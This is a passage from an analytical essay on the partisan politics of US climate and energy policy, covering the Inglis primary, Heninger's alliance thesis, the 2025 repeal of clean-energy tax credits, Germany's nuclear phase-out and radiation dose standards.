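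A month before the Senate gave up, Representative Inglis lost a runoff for the Republican nomination in his South Carolina district by 71% to 29%. The winner, prosecutor Trey Gowdy, portrayed him as a Washington insider who had strayed from conservative values, according to Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* (2010). Climate change was one of several complaints. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go* called his vote for the 2008 bank bailout his "biggest sin" and also listed his opposition to sending more troops to Iraq. Inglis ranked his statements about global warming above both, in an interview summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *GOPers Learn the Perils of Being 'Politically Incorrect' on Climate*. He also blamed his refusal to go along with conspiracy theories about President Obama, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis (R) of South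 Carolina*.

With that many offences, it is impossible to say how many votes he lost over climate. The exact number may not have mattered much to other Republicans in Congress, who had seen a colleague with a conservative record speak up for climate science and lose by more than 40 points. Schmalensee and Stavins consider primaries an important reason the parties moved apart. Few people vote in them, and those who do tend to hold the strongest views. Their example is McCain, who ran for president as a moderate in 2008 but had become a solid conservative by 2010, when a Tea Party candidate challenged him for the Senate nomination.

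### Alliances, or a clash of interests

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied this history for the organisation AI Impacts, argues that the split was avoidable. In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, he offers comparisons across time and between countries as evidence that it was not built into environmentalism.

The comparison across time relies on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since 1974 whether the country spends too little on the environment. In the 1970s Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say so. Support rose in both parties during the 1980s, but faster among Republicans, and by the end of the decade the gap had closed, with more than 70% of each party wanting more spending. Over the next 20 years Republican support fell steeply while Democratic support barely moved. Gallup, which began asking similar questions in 1997,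 found a gap of 15 points that year and more than 50 by 2021. Answers to the spending question may also reflect views on government spending in general, support for which fell in the early 1990s. But Republican voters' support for environmental spending rose during the 1980s, even though their party was committed to small government throughout the decade.

Heninger compares countries using a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, in which people were asked whether they would change how they live and work to help reduce the effects of climate change. In seven places (the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore), the left and the right did not differ significantly. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. General political conflict does not explain the American gap, since France and South Korea are also bitterly divided but had almost no gap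 on this question. Where there was a gap, the left was more willing to change, so environmentalism does seem to lean left, though in most countries much less than in the United States.

Heninger concludes that the cause was particular people's choices of allies. In the early 1980s Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Environmental groups made global warming a main issue in the late 1980s, and in 1992 the Sierra Club and others endorsed Bill Clinton for president, with Gore as his running mate. As Heninger sums up the argument in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, environmentalists and climate scientists did not pursue similar alliances with Republicans, "who were still receptive at the time".

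In 1989, fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars opposing climate policy and worked with conservative think tanks. Most of those think tanks had no public position on climate change until about 1996. Heninger takes this as a sign that environmentalists still had time to win some of them over.

He also blames two Democratic proposals. Clinton's 1993 proposal would have taxed energy rather than carbon, so it would have fallen on nuclear and hydroelectric power as well as coal. Congress rejected it, and some members who had supported it suffered in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. In 1997 the administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. The Senate had voted unanimously against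 any such treaty a few months earlier. Researchers surveyed the public before and after the Kyoto debate and found that overall support for action had not changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the treaty and strong Republicans away from it.

To measure how partisanship affected the passage of environmental laws, Heninger counted the major ones enacted in each presidential term since 1945. He took the laws that two congressional research bodies list as significant and added their major amendments and precursors. Congress passed clearly more of them between the 1960s and the 1980s than in earlier or later decades. Similarly, the Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Some slowdown would be natural once the basic laws on air, water and waste existed, and counting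 amendments only partly allows for that. The count also has no category for energy subsidies, which were the core of the 2022 climate law.

A critic who reviewed Heninger's report as if for an academic conference accepts that the polarisation happened and finds it somewhat persuasive that Clinton and Gore helped to cause it, but objects to Heninger blaming the environmental movement. Apart from what Gore and Clinton did, the report contains little about the movement's choices in those years, and hardly any evidence that congressional Republicans or conservative think tanks would have accepted an overture from environmentalists. Heninger never says what environmentalists should have done differently or what would have followed, and they could not simply have created a Republican counterpart to Al Gore. He also argues largely by elimination, rejecting other explanations until his own remains,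 which is risky when a change has many causes.

The review offers the rival explanation that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and were both strong enough to win the backing of a major party. The conflict broke out in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits.

The comparison between countries fits this explanation better than Heninger allows. Of the seven places without a gap, all but the United Kingdom produce little coal, oil or gas, so few producers there stand to lose from a climate policy. The United Kingdom fits less well because it has a large oil and gas industry in the North Sea. Acid rain is also harder to explain this way. Coal companies and environmentalists had opposing interests in 1990 too, but their conflict divided regions rather than parties. The stakes were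 lower then, because a power plant could meet the sulphur cap by buying coal with less sulphur, whereas a strict enough carbon cap threatens the whole coal industry.

A clash of interests can explain why the opposition to carbon policy was so determined, but not why nearly all of it ended up in one party. Before 1990, fossil fuel companies had no strong tendency to favour Republicans, even though Republicans were the more business-friendly party and oil production was already concentrated in states that leaned Republican. Alliances probably caused this concentration in one party, as the coalition theory of parties would predict. The weakest part of Heninger's argument is the claim that environmental groups could have prevented it, because the industry had its own reasons to seek a political ally and would have kept seeking one.

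### Democratic voices in the news

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined whether voters learned of these alliances from news coverage. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and used automated analysis of news reports to track possible influences on it. Changes in scepticism were associated with cues from party politicians, most strongly with those from Democrats, even among Republican voters. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, because polls and news reports alone cannot establish the direction of causation.

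The carbon-pricing experiment could not show whether Republicans were following their own party or reacting against the other party. Merkley and Stecula's results suggest that reaction against the Democrats accounts for much of the effect. Hearing climate warnings from Democrats could be enough to make Republicans sceptical, even if their own leaders expressed no scepticism. However, Democrats talk most about the climate when they are trying to pass legislation, which is also when industry and Republican politicians campaign hardest against it. A correlation over time could easily attribute the effect of one side's messages to the other's.

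Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, supports the general idea. Conservatives who follow the news closely are more sceptical about climate change than those who don't, but following the news makes no difference to their views on evolution. Scientists largely agree about both subjects. If conservatives simply distrusted science, or had thought the matter through for themselves, there would be no obvious reason for news to affect their views on only one of them.

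Gore may have alienated Republicans just by being a prominent Democrat who talked constantly about global warming, regardless of what he proposed. Heninger's advice to find Republican allies only partly solves this problem for advocates. An issue needs a champion to reach Congress, and in a two-party system any champion prominent enough to get it there is likely to put off some of the other party.

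### How much the cost of carbon explains

The sulphur programme cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year in 2000 prices. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the net cost of Waxman-Markey's carbon market in 2020 at $22 billion a year, or about $175 per household. After allowing for inflation, that is roughly 9 to 35 times as much. The difference would have looked smaller to legislators at the time, because 1990 forecasts of the sulphur programme's cost were well above the actual cost.

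Even $22 billion was modest, about 0.2% of households' after-tax income, and the poorest fifth of households would have gained slightly. In separate testimony, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would make the economy 1% to 3.5% smaller in 2050 than it would otherwise have been. It expected the economy to be about two and a half times its 2009 size by then. *CBO Grossly Underestimates Cost of Cap and Trade*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation (Kreutzer, Loris and Campbell 2009), argued that the true cost would be far higher and that the bill would have virtually no effect on the climate. Schmalensee and Stavins complain that conservatives attacked the instrument instead of debating risks and costs, but at least some conservatives did debate costs.

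The net figure also understates the political difficulty. The cost was $110 billion, or $890 per household, before counting what households would get back through free permits, rebates and tax credits. People would have paid higher prices every time they bought fuel, while much of the compensation would have reached them indirectly, for example through returns on shares. Job losses, which the estimate left out, would have fallen on a small number of workers and their towns. And while the health benefits of cutting sulphur went to Americans, most of the benefit of cutting carbon goes to other countries, which may not make cuts of their own.

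All this gives good reason to expect fewer votes for a carbon cap than for a sulphur cap, but much less reason to expect nearly all the lost votes to be Republican. In *Carbon Geography*, Cragg, Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the influence of local cost on the Waxman-Markey vote from that of ideology. They compared representatives by their district's income, its carbon emissions per head and their own position on a scale from liberal to conservative. Both local cost and ideology influenced the vote, but ideology had a much larger effect. Doubling a district's emissions per head lowered the chance of a yes vote by 15 percentage points, while moving one standard deviation towards the conservative end of the scale lowered it by 60. As a check, they ran the same analysis on the 2010 vote on President Obama's health care bill, where a district's emissions should not matter, and found that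 emissions had no significant effect.

A representative's ideology is different from the ideological coding of a risk, though. Cragg and colleagues placed representatives on the scale by their votes on all subjects, including environmental ones, so the measure partly contains what it is meant to explain. It also combines party loyalty with sincere opposition to regulation. And districts that burn a lot of carbon may elect conservatives for that reason, in which case some of the apparent effect of ideology is due to cost.

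In the House, support fell from 96% in 1990 to 83% in 2009 among Democrats, a drop of 13 points, and from 87% to 4% among Republicans, a drop of 83. If the higher cost of carbon put off both parties equally, it would account for 13 of those 83 points. Republicans also tended to represent places with more to lose. Districts whose representatives voted no emitted nearly twice as much carbon per head as those whose representatives voted yes, and by Cragg and colleagues' estimate this difference accounts for up to another 15 points. On these rough assumptions, cost explains about a third of the fall in Republican support. The true share could be larger, because loyalty to a new Democratic president probably kept some Democrats from opposing the bill over its cost.

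Coding may not explain all of the other two thirds. By 2009 the parties had moved apart on almost every subject, partly because moderates had been losing their seats or retiring for decades, and a Republican Party that conservative might have rejected the sulphur programme too. The recession had also made voters less concerned about the climate. But neither general polarisation nor the recession can explain why Americans were more divided over the environment than over nearly anything else. That extra division is the part most likely to come from how the risk was coded.

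## Clean energy subsidies: what the 2025 US repeal cut and kept

After the 2009 carbon bill failed, Democrats turned from charging polluters to subsidising their competitors. In 2022 they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate law built mainly on tax credits. Republicans repealed much of it in July 2025 through a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Neither law received a single vote from the other party. The 2025 law ended support early for wind, solar and electric cars but kept it for nuclear power, geothermal power and carbon capture. Because the same Congress decided on all these technologies in one law, a change of period or president cannot explain why some fared better than others, though differences in cost, maturity and industrial backing might.

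### How the 2022 credits worked

Older tax credits covered only named energy sources, which included wind but not nuclear. The 2022 law replaced the two largest with "technology-neutral" credits for plants that start running in 2025 or later. Any power plant could qualify if its greenhouse gas emissions were zero or less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026). The tax authorities ruled that solar, wind, nuclear, hydroelectric, geothermal and marine plants always pass this test. The owner of any other kind of plant can ask the Department of Energy to assess it.

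The owner of a clean power plant chooses between two credits. One pays 3 cents for every kilowatt-hour generated over ten years, and the other repays 30% of the construction cost. These rates apply only if the builder meets rules on wages and apprenticeships. A wind farm that generates 300 million kilowatt-hours a year would earn $9 million a year, or $90 million over ten years, from the first credit. If it cost $200 million to build, it would get $60 million from the second, but much sooner. Batteries don't generate electricity, so their owners can claim only the construction credit. Separate credits in the same law supported electric cars, hydrogen, existing reactors and carbon capture.

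The table draws on the Congressional Research Service and on a comparison by a law firm, Cravath's *“One Big Beautiful Bill” Enacted* (2025).

| Technology | Credit under the 2022 law | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033 | Credit only if construction started by 4 July 2026 or the plant runs by the end of 2027 |
| Electric vehicles | Up to $7,500 for a new car | Ended for vehicles bought after 30 September 2025 |
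| Hydrogen | About $3 per kilogram at most, if construction starts by the end of 2032 | Deadline moved to the end of 2027 |
| Battery and other storage | Full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033 | Same deadline |
| Geothermal and new nuclear plants | Full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033 | Same deadline |
| Existing nuclear plants | Credit for electricity sold until the end of 2032 | Same deadline |
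| Carbon capture | Up to $85 a ton for burying carbon dioxide from a chimney, less for reusing it | Reuse now earns $85 too |

The surviving credits have new limits on Chinese and certain other foreign ownership. Those for power plants and batteries also limit foreign parts. If the Treasury applies these limits strictly, they could shrink a credit that looks unchanged in the table.

### How nuclear power escaped first

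A House committee first proposed to start phasing out the electricity credits in 2029. Conservatives such as Chip Roy of Texas wanted full repeal, and the bill the House passed on 22 May 2025 came much closer to that. To get the credits, developers would have had to start building a plant within 60 days of the law's enactment and have it running by the end of 2028. The rule covered geothermal and hydroelectric plants as well as wind farms, although conservatives generally like both geothermal and hydroelectric power. Only new nuclear plants got an easier rule, which required only that construction start by the end of 2028. According to the Washington Examiner's *Final House GOP megabill accelerates clean energy cuts, with relief for nuclear*, this exception followed a plea from Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whom House Republicans had called into a meeting the night before the vote.

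The Senate spared the other sources. A June draft, summarised by the accountancy firm EY (2025), aimed the phase-down specifically at wind and solar. The Senate text of 28 June also added an excise tax on new wind and solar plants, according to *Economic Impacts of U.S. Senate “One Big Beautiful Bill Act” Energy Provisions* (2025), but senators dropped it before the final vote. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 votes to 214.

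### Republican opinion on wind and solar

Wind and solar power used to be the most popular forms of energy development among Republicans. In 2020, 84% of them favoured expanding solar power and 75% favoured expanding wind power. By the spring of 2025, those figures had fallen to 61% and 48%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views on Energy at the Start of Trump's Second Term* (2025). Democratic support barely changed, at 91% for solar and 87% for wind. The partisan gap grew from roughly 7 points to 30 on solar and from roughly 12 to 39 on wind.

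Republican support for renewable energy has continued to fall. In 2020, 65% of Republicans said the country should prioritize renewable energy over fossil fuels. In March 2026, 28% did, and 71% put fossil fuels first, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). The share who wanted the government to encourage wind and solar production fell from 54% in 2022 to 44%.

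Some of this could be a reasonable response to experience. Asked how wind and solar power compare with other sources in cost to consumers, more Republicans say they cost more than say they cost less. Solar farms are cheap to build, but the power lines and backup plants that go with them are not. Party loyalty is a better explanation for the change in Republicans' views of wind power's environmental effects. The share who say wind power is worse for the environment than most other sources rose from 17% to 29% in five years, even though wind turbines became no dirtier in that time.

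Most of the fall in support came before the repeal, while President Biden was promoting wind and solar power as climate policy. In *Glass Half Full*, a study of the power sector for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bermel (2026) notes that Congress had always extended the wind and solar credits with votes from both parties. Bermel writes that many leading Republicans turned against clean energy, and even against new power lines, in reaction to the 2022 law. But most Republicans still favoured more solar power when the House voted to cut the solar credit. Their representatives had turned against solar power more than they had, though a person can want more solar farms without wanting to subsidise them.

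### Maturity, cost and industrial allies

In *A Year Later, Trump’s Big Beautiful Bill Act*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Hart points out that the law cut support for mature technologies and kept it for less mature ones. Building more wind and solar farms in America would hardly reduce their cost elsewhere. Enhanced geothermal plants, advanced reactors and long-duration storage are expensive now but could become much cheaper as more are built, as solar panels did. Subsidizing them could therefore cut more emissions worldwide than the credits Congress removed. Hart does not claim that this was the motive, but Republicans argued that wind and solar power should by now survive without subsidies.

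This argument supports much of the outcome but poorly explains how Congress reached it. The House gave relief to new reactors but not to enhanced geothermal power, which is no more mature. Hydroelectric plants and existing reactors kept their credits even though they are decades old. Congress also extended a credit for biofuels, including corn ethanol, by two years. Clean hydrogen is still expensive and unproven at scale, yet it lost five years of support.

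Republicans also needed savings to offset tax cuts elsewhere in the law, and they found the most in the largest credits. Ending three credits for electric vehicles was projected to save about $190 billion by 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cost explains less about what happened to smaller credits. The table shows three with nearly the same projected cost, using figures from the agency's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

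| Credit | Saving from full repeal, 2026–2033 (2023 estimate) | Saving from the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from new zero-emission plants | $25.2 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Electricity from existing reactors | $24.9 billion | None |
| Carbon capture | $27.6 billion | None ($10.9 billion of extra spending) |

The methods behind the two columns differ somewhat, but that could hardly make a cut look like an increase. A government that only wanted to save money would have cut all three.

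The 2025 law probably favours carbon capture partly because companies inject carbon dioxide into ageing wells to push out more oil. The 2022 law paid less for this than for burying the gas permanently, but the new law pays the same for both. *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, describes the equal rate as a commitment to the American oil and gas industry. The law also favours hydrogen made from natural gas. Its producers can use the carbon capture credit until 2032 if they capture the carbon dioxide, while producers who use wind or solar electricity depend on the hydrogen credit, which now ends five years early.

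Oil companies had much less to gain from sparing nuclear power, and batteries compete with gas plants. The effect of lobbying in general is harder to assess. Nuclear advocates warned that an early cut-off would threaten new reactors, but other energy companies also defended their credits, and many Republican senators supported them. The nuclear industry may have had a more sympathetic audience. Republicans favoured nuclear power over solar and wind in Pew's 2025 survey, which ended less than three weeks before the House vote.

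Ideological coding fits the law's treatment of nuclear power and of wind, solar and electric cars, the best-known parts of Biden's climate programme. It does not fit the treatment of batteries, which kept their credit even though they mostly support solar farms. Maturity and cost can explain where Republicans looked for savings, and alliances with the oil, farm and nuclear industries can explain many of the exceptions. Coding is most useful for explaining measures that went beyond ending a subsidy. The law doubled the rent that wind developers pay on federal land and cut the royalty on federal coal from 12.5% to 7%, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The idea that mature technologies should compete without subsidies does not explain either change.

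### Construction after the repeal

*Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ law was supposed to kill clean energy. It didn’t* (McCarthy and Krawczyk, 2026) reports that solar, wind and battery projects made up more than 90% of the power plants that came online in the United States in 2025. The country added 53 gigawatts of capacity that year, the most since 2002, including 27 gigawatts of solar and 15 of batteries. Developers planned another 86 gigawatts for 2026, 93% of it solar, batteries and wind, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Texas accounted for 40% of the planned solar capacity and 53% of the planned batteries. Nuclear power, which kept its tax credits, added 0.06 gigawatts in 2025, according to Electrek (2026).

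These figures are a poor measure of the repeal's effect so far, because developers decided on most of 2025's new plants years earlier, when they expected to receive the credits. Many also rushed to start construction before the July 2026 deadline, and those projects will keep opening until about 2030.

*What Passage of the “One Big Beautiful Bill” Means for US Energy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimated that the country would add 57–62% less clean capacity between 2025 and 2035 than it would have with the credits. Bermel estimates that 74% of the growth will survive the repeal. These estimates are closer than they look, because Bermel counts growth from 2021, including years of construction that the repeal could not affect, and averages the result over a decade in which the losses increase. In Bermel's study, clean capacity grows to 2.4 times its starting size by 2035 instead of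 3.3 times, so about 61% of the growth survives by the final year. That share would be lower if the count started in 2025.

The losses also vary by technology. Bermel expects about 80% of the planned growth in large solar farms to survive, but only 47% of the growth in onshore wind, which costs more upfront, takes longer to develop and is unlikely to get much cheaper soon. Electric cars fell to 5.9% of new car sales in the second quarter of 2026, down about two percentage points from a year earlier, according to Axios' *Clean energy hurt but resilient one year after GOP budget law* (2026). Demand was already disappointing before the credits ended, so the repeal may not account for the whole drop.

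Solar power can spread under a hostile government because its buyers don't need to care about the climate. American electricity demand is growing faster than at any time since the Second World War, partly because of data centres, and a shortage of turbines has delayed new gas plants. A power company that needs electricity soon will buy solar panels and batteries if they are the cheapest equipment available. Bermel adds that they are cheapest mainly where the grid has spare transmission lines and enough other plants to cover calm or dark hours. Some developers say they are better off without the credits, and the head of Cypress Creek Renewables, a solar company, said extending them "would not be good for the industry".

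### Permits and cancelled leases

Low prices do not help a developer who cannot get a permit. The Pentagon reviews plans for wind turbines because turbines can interfere with military radar, and in November 2026 about 400 onshore wind projects were waiting for it to act. Three months earlier, a federal judge had ordered the Pentagon to complete the stalled reviews, according to Tamborrino (2026), in *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*. DiGangi (2026), in *Around 400 onshore wind projects await DOD action, official tells court*, reports that the official in charge blamed a lack of staff. The groups suing the Pentagon say that reviews stopped after that official took office.

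Courts have blocked several overt attempts to stop wind power. They overturned orders to halt work on five wind projects, and in June 2026 the Interior Department dropped its appeal of a ruling against its pause on new wind approvals (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*). The administration then turned to buyouts, which need only the companies' agreement. It refunds what companies paid for the right to build offshore wind farms, and in return they give up their leases. The developer Invenergy gave up four leases for $765 million and will put the money into gas and geothermal projects (McDermott, 2026, *Trump administration to buy back another energy company's offshore wind leases*). By August, the refunds totaled nearly $4 billion (McDermott, 2026, *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases*).

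Interior Secretary Doug Burgum defends the buybacks as a shift towards dependable energy that will lower bills. The buybacks are hard to reconcile with the budget argument for the repeal, since the government is now paying to prevent construction that it had stopped subsidising. The oil industry's influence does not explain the permit delays well. Bermel reports that oil and gas companies have pressed the administration to treat all technologies alike, because they want a bipartisan deal that would speed up permits for their own projects. President Trump's personal dislike of wind turbines, which he calls ugly, may matter as much as his party's coding of the issue.

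A law to speed up permits would help clean energy most, because clean projects make up about 95% of the queue for connection to the grid. Some of the Republicans who turned against new power lines after 2022 have started to support them again since Congress cut the wind and solar credits. But talks on a permitting law have repeatedly stalled, and according to Utility Dive, a trade publication, some Democrats have obstructed them because the administration blocked offshore wind farms.

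## Nuclear power: phase-outs, exclusions and the radiation standard

Republicans like nuclear power more than Democrats do, and much of the Democratic doubt dates from the 1970s, when the environmental movement began to oppose reactors. As a result, many of the people who later worried most about global warming already distrusted one of the larger remedies for it. That distrust contributed to reactor closures in Germany and to the exclusion of nuclear power from many American renewable energy laws. Since 2025 politicians have also fought over a safeguard against radiation, the rule that nuclear plants keep doses as low as they reasonably can.

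### How environmentalists turned against reactors

American conservationists did not at first oppose nuclear power. In the 1960s the leaders of the Sierra Club accepted a reactor at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, partly to keep it away from sand dunes they wanted to preserve. The club's executive director, David Brower, left in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against reactors. The Sierra Club came out against new reactors in 1974.

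Opponents of nuclear power feared accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Many also distrusted the large companies that built reactors and the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency that both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split the agency up in 1974. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Two years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and about 200,000 people rallied in New York against nuclear power. In West Germany, protesters occupied a site at Wyhl in 1975, and veterans of such campaigns helped found the Green party in 1980.

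Economic pressures, as well as the movement, stalled American reactor building. Power companies were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast, while interest rates and construction costs were rising.

### Ideology among scientists, journalists and officials

Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that worry about new technologies among some influential groups was partly a surrogate for criticism of American society. Using surveys of several such groups, they found that views of nuclear risk followed ideology. They also compared scientists' views of nuclear power with journalists' views, news coverage and what the public believed scientists thought. They concluded that journalists' politics influenced the coverage, and that the coverage was partly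 why the public misjudged scientific opinion.

On this account, liberal journalists should doubt claims of safety most, while scientists should judge them without ideological bias. *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies* (Plutzer and colleagues, 1998) tested both predictions with a telephone survey of randomly chosen scientists, journalists and federal policymakers. Ideology influenced judgements of safety in all three groups, including scientists. Profession still made a small difference after the researchers allowed for ideology and other characteristics.

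The survey supports half of Rothman and Lichter's theory. Political views did influence expert opinion on reactors, but scientists were not exempt. The survey also does not show whether left-wing experts overestimated the danger, right-wing experts underestimated it, or both, because it had no independent measure of the risk.

### Germany's closures

The German Greens entered the national government in 1998 as partners of the Social Democrats, and in 2000 the coalition agreed with power companies to close the country's reactors gradually. Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors offline. That June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all 17 reactors by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few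 months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Such a lopsided vote was not very partisan. The Greens had made closing the plants a condition of sharing power, as the coalition theory of parties would predict, but a conservative chancellor made the final decision, facing a frightened public. By then, opposition to nuclear power had spread well beyond the group that started it.

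*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that closing ten reactors between 2011 and 2017 cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a statistical model on hourly records of power plants' output to predict how the other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. A 2019 draft gave a higher cost, about $12 billion a year, and some 1,100 additional deaths annually. In that draft, even the largest estimates of the benefits of closure, namely fewer accidents and less waste, were far smaller than the cost.

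Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany generated roughly half as much electricity from coal in 2023 as in 2010, while the share of renewable electricity rose from about a sixth to about half. This doesn't contradict the estimate, which compares Germany with a version of itself that kept its reactors, where coal power could have fallen faster. A better objection is that the model holds the rest of the energy system fixed. The political bargain that closed the reactors also sustained generous subsidies for wind and solar power, so a Germany that kept its reactors might have built fewer turbines and panels. Under the European Union's cap on carbon dioxide, some of the additional German emissions may also have displaced emissions elsewhere, although a large surplus of permits in those years weakened that effect. Neither objection weakens the estimate of deaths over the years studied much,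 because soot from German chimneys harms the people downwind regardless of the cap.

### Exclusion from American renewable mandates

More than half of American states have passed a renewable portfolio standard, a law that requires power companies to get a minimum share of their electricity from sources such as wind and solar. Most of these laws do not count nuclear power toward that share, so they give power companies no incentive to keep reactors open. A state that gets 30% of its electricity from reactors, 10% from wind and 60% from gas could meet a 40% renewable target by replacing the reactors with wind farms, without burning any less gas.

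There is also a good argument for the exclusion. If existing reactors counted in that state, its companies would meet the target on the first day and build nothing. Legislators mostly wanted to create a market for young technologies whose costs could fall, and old reactors didn't need one. That argument doesn't apply to new reactor designs, which are also immature. The word "renewable" also excludes any plant that burns or splits a mined fuel, whatever its emissions, so it was an awkward category for legislators who cared mainly about carbon dioxide.

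Some states later addressed the gap. New York and Illinois created separate payments in 2016 to keep struggling reactors open, and several states have since set targets for "clean" or "carbon-free" electricity, broader terms that can include nuclear power.

### More support, but the same partisan gap

Public support for nuclear power has grown in both parties. The table uses two Pew questions, so only rows that share a question are comparable. The figures for 2020 and 2025 come from Radtke's *Support for renewables shrinks as fossil fuel interest grows*, and the others come from Pew Research Center.

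| Question and year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour nuclear power, 2020 | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| Favour nuclear power, 2025 | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Government should encourage it, 2022 | 42% | 32% | 10 |
| Government should encourage it, 2026 | 54% | 38% | 16 |

Measured by the partisan gap alone, the ideological coding of nuclear power has not weakened. But about half of Democrats now favour it, so a Democratic politician who supports it no longer defies most of the party. The gap is also much smaller than the gap for wind and solar power, which was 41 points in 2026 on the question about government encouragement.

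Congress has moved further than the public. In 2024 it passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors. It also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, to rewrite its mission statement so that safety regulation would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power. The Senate approved the act 88 to 2 and the House 393 to 13, in a package that also renewed grants for fire departments.

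Use lags behind enactment, chiefly because reactors are expensive to build and would remain so even if party opinion changed. The latest American expansion, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost $35 billion and took 15 years, according to Radtke.

Bullock and Courtel's *Using consensus messaging and social identity to influence perceptions about nuclear power* reports an experiment with 1,624 Americans. Each participant guessed what share of scientists, their own party or the other party supported expanding nuclear power, saw the real figure for five seconds and then guessed again. The figure for scientists, 65%, raised guesses by about 9 points more than the party figures did. It moved conservatives less than liberals, even though conservatives like nuclear power more, which suggests that they distrusted the scientists rather than the case for nuclear power.

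People who saw their own party's figure raised their guesses by about 7 points less than the comparison group. Guesses rose by 6.7 points across the whole experiment, which implies that people shown their own party's figure either didn't change their guesses or raised them by about 2 points. Bullock and Courtel's own averages therefore don't support their comparison to a backfire effect, in which a message pushes people the wrong way. These people may have known their own party better and had less to correct.

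A new guess is a poor measure of persuasion because participants had just read the answer. The experiment's analyses conflict on whether higher guesses were associated with more favourable views of nuclear power. Calling the technology "atomic" instead of "nuclear" did not change opinions of it and slightly lowered trust in scientists.

### The linear no-threshold model

Very high doses of radiation kill tissue, and below some threshold that damage does not occur. Cancer is different, because radiation changes the chance of getting it and not how severe it is. Regulators estimate that chance with the linear no-threshold model, under which any dose adds some risk and twice the dose adds twice the risk:

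excess risk = slope × dose

The American unit of radiation dose is the rem. A chest X-ray gives roughly 10 millirem, or 0.01 rem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* uses a slope of 0.0005 fatal cancers per rem. Somebody who lives beside a nuclear plant and receives 10 millirem a year for 70 years accumulates 0.7 rem, which at that slope gives an excess risk of 0.00035, or about 1 in 2,900. The excess risk is about 1 in 1,140 at 25 millirem a year and about 1 in 290 at 100 millirem a year, the legal limit for the public. The ordinary risk of dying from cancer is about 1 in 5.

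The limit for workers is 5 rem a year, 50 times the limit for the public. At the same risk per rem, a worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 40 years would face an excess risk of 10%. Hardly any worker comes near that dose, partly because employers have had to keep doses well below the limit.

Nobody can confirm the slope directly at very low doses. Even a lifetime of exposure at the public limit would raise the risk of dying from cancer from 20% to 20.35%. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would have to follow about 200,000 exposed people and as many unexposed ones until they died, with the two groups alike in smoking, diet and everything else. Scientists instead extend the line down from higher doses, largely using data on survivors of the atomic bombs. Cells can repair some damage, so the true risk at low doses might be smaller than the line predicts. But *A closer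 look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that two very large continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear association between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. The Commission cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

### Doses "as low as reasonably achievable"

If every dose of radiation carries some risk, even a dose below the legal limit is not completely safe. Since 1971, American regulators have therefore also required that doses below the limit be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The word "reasonably" allows costs to be weighed against benefits.

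Suppose ten workers will each receive 0.4 rem while repairing a pump, and a lead shield would halve their doses. The shield would avoid 0.2 rem per worker, or 2 person-rem in total. The Commission values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 prices, which is about $10 million per death prevented under its estimate of deaths per person-rem. The shield is therefore worth $10,400. The employer should install it if it costs $6,000 but can reasonably leave it out if it costs $50,000.

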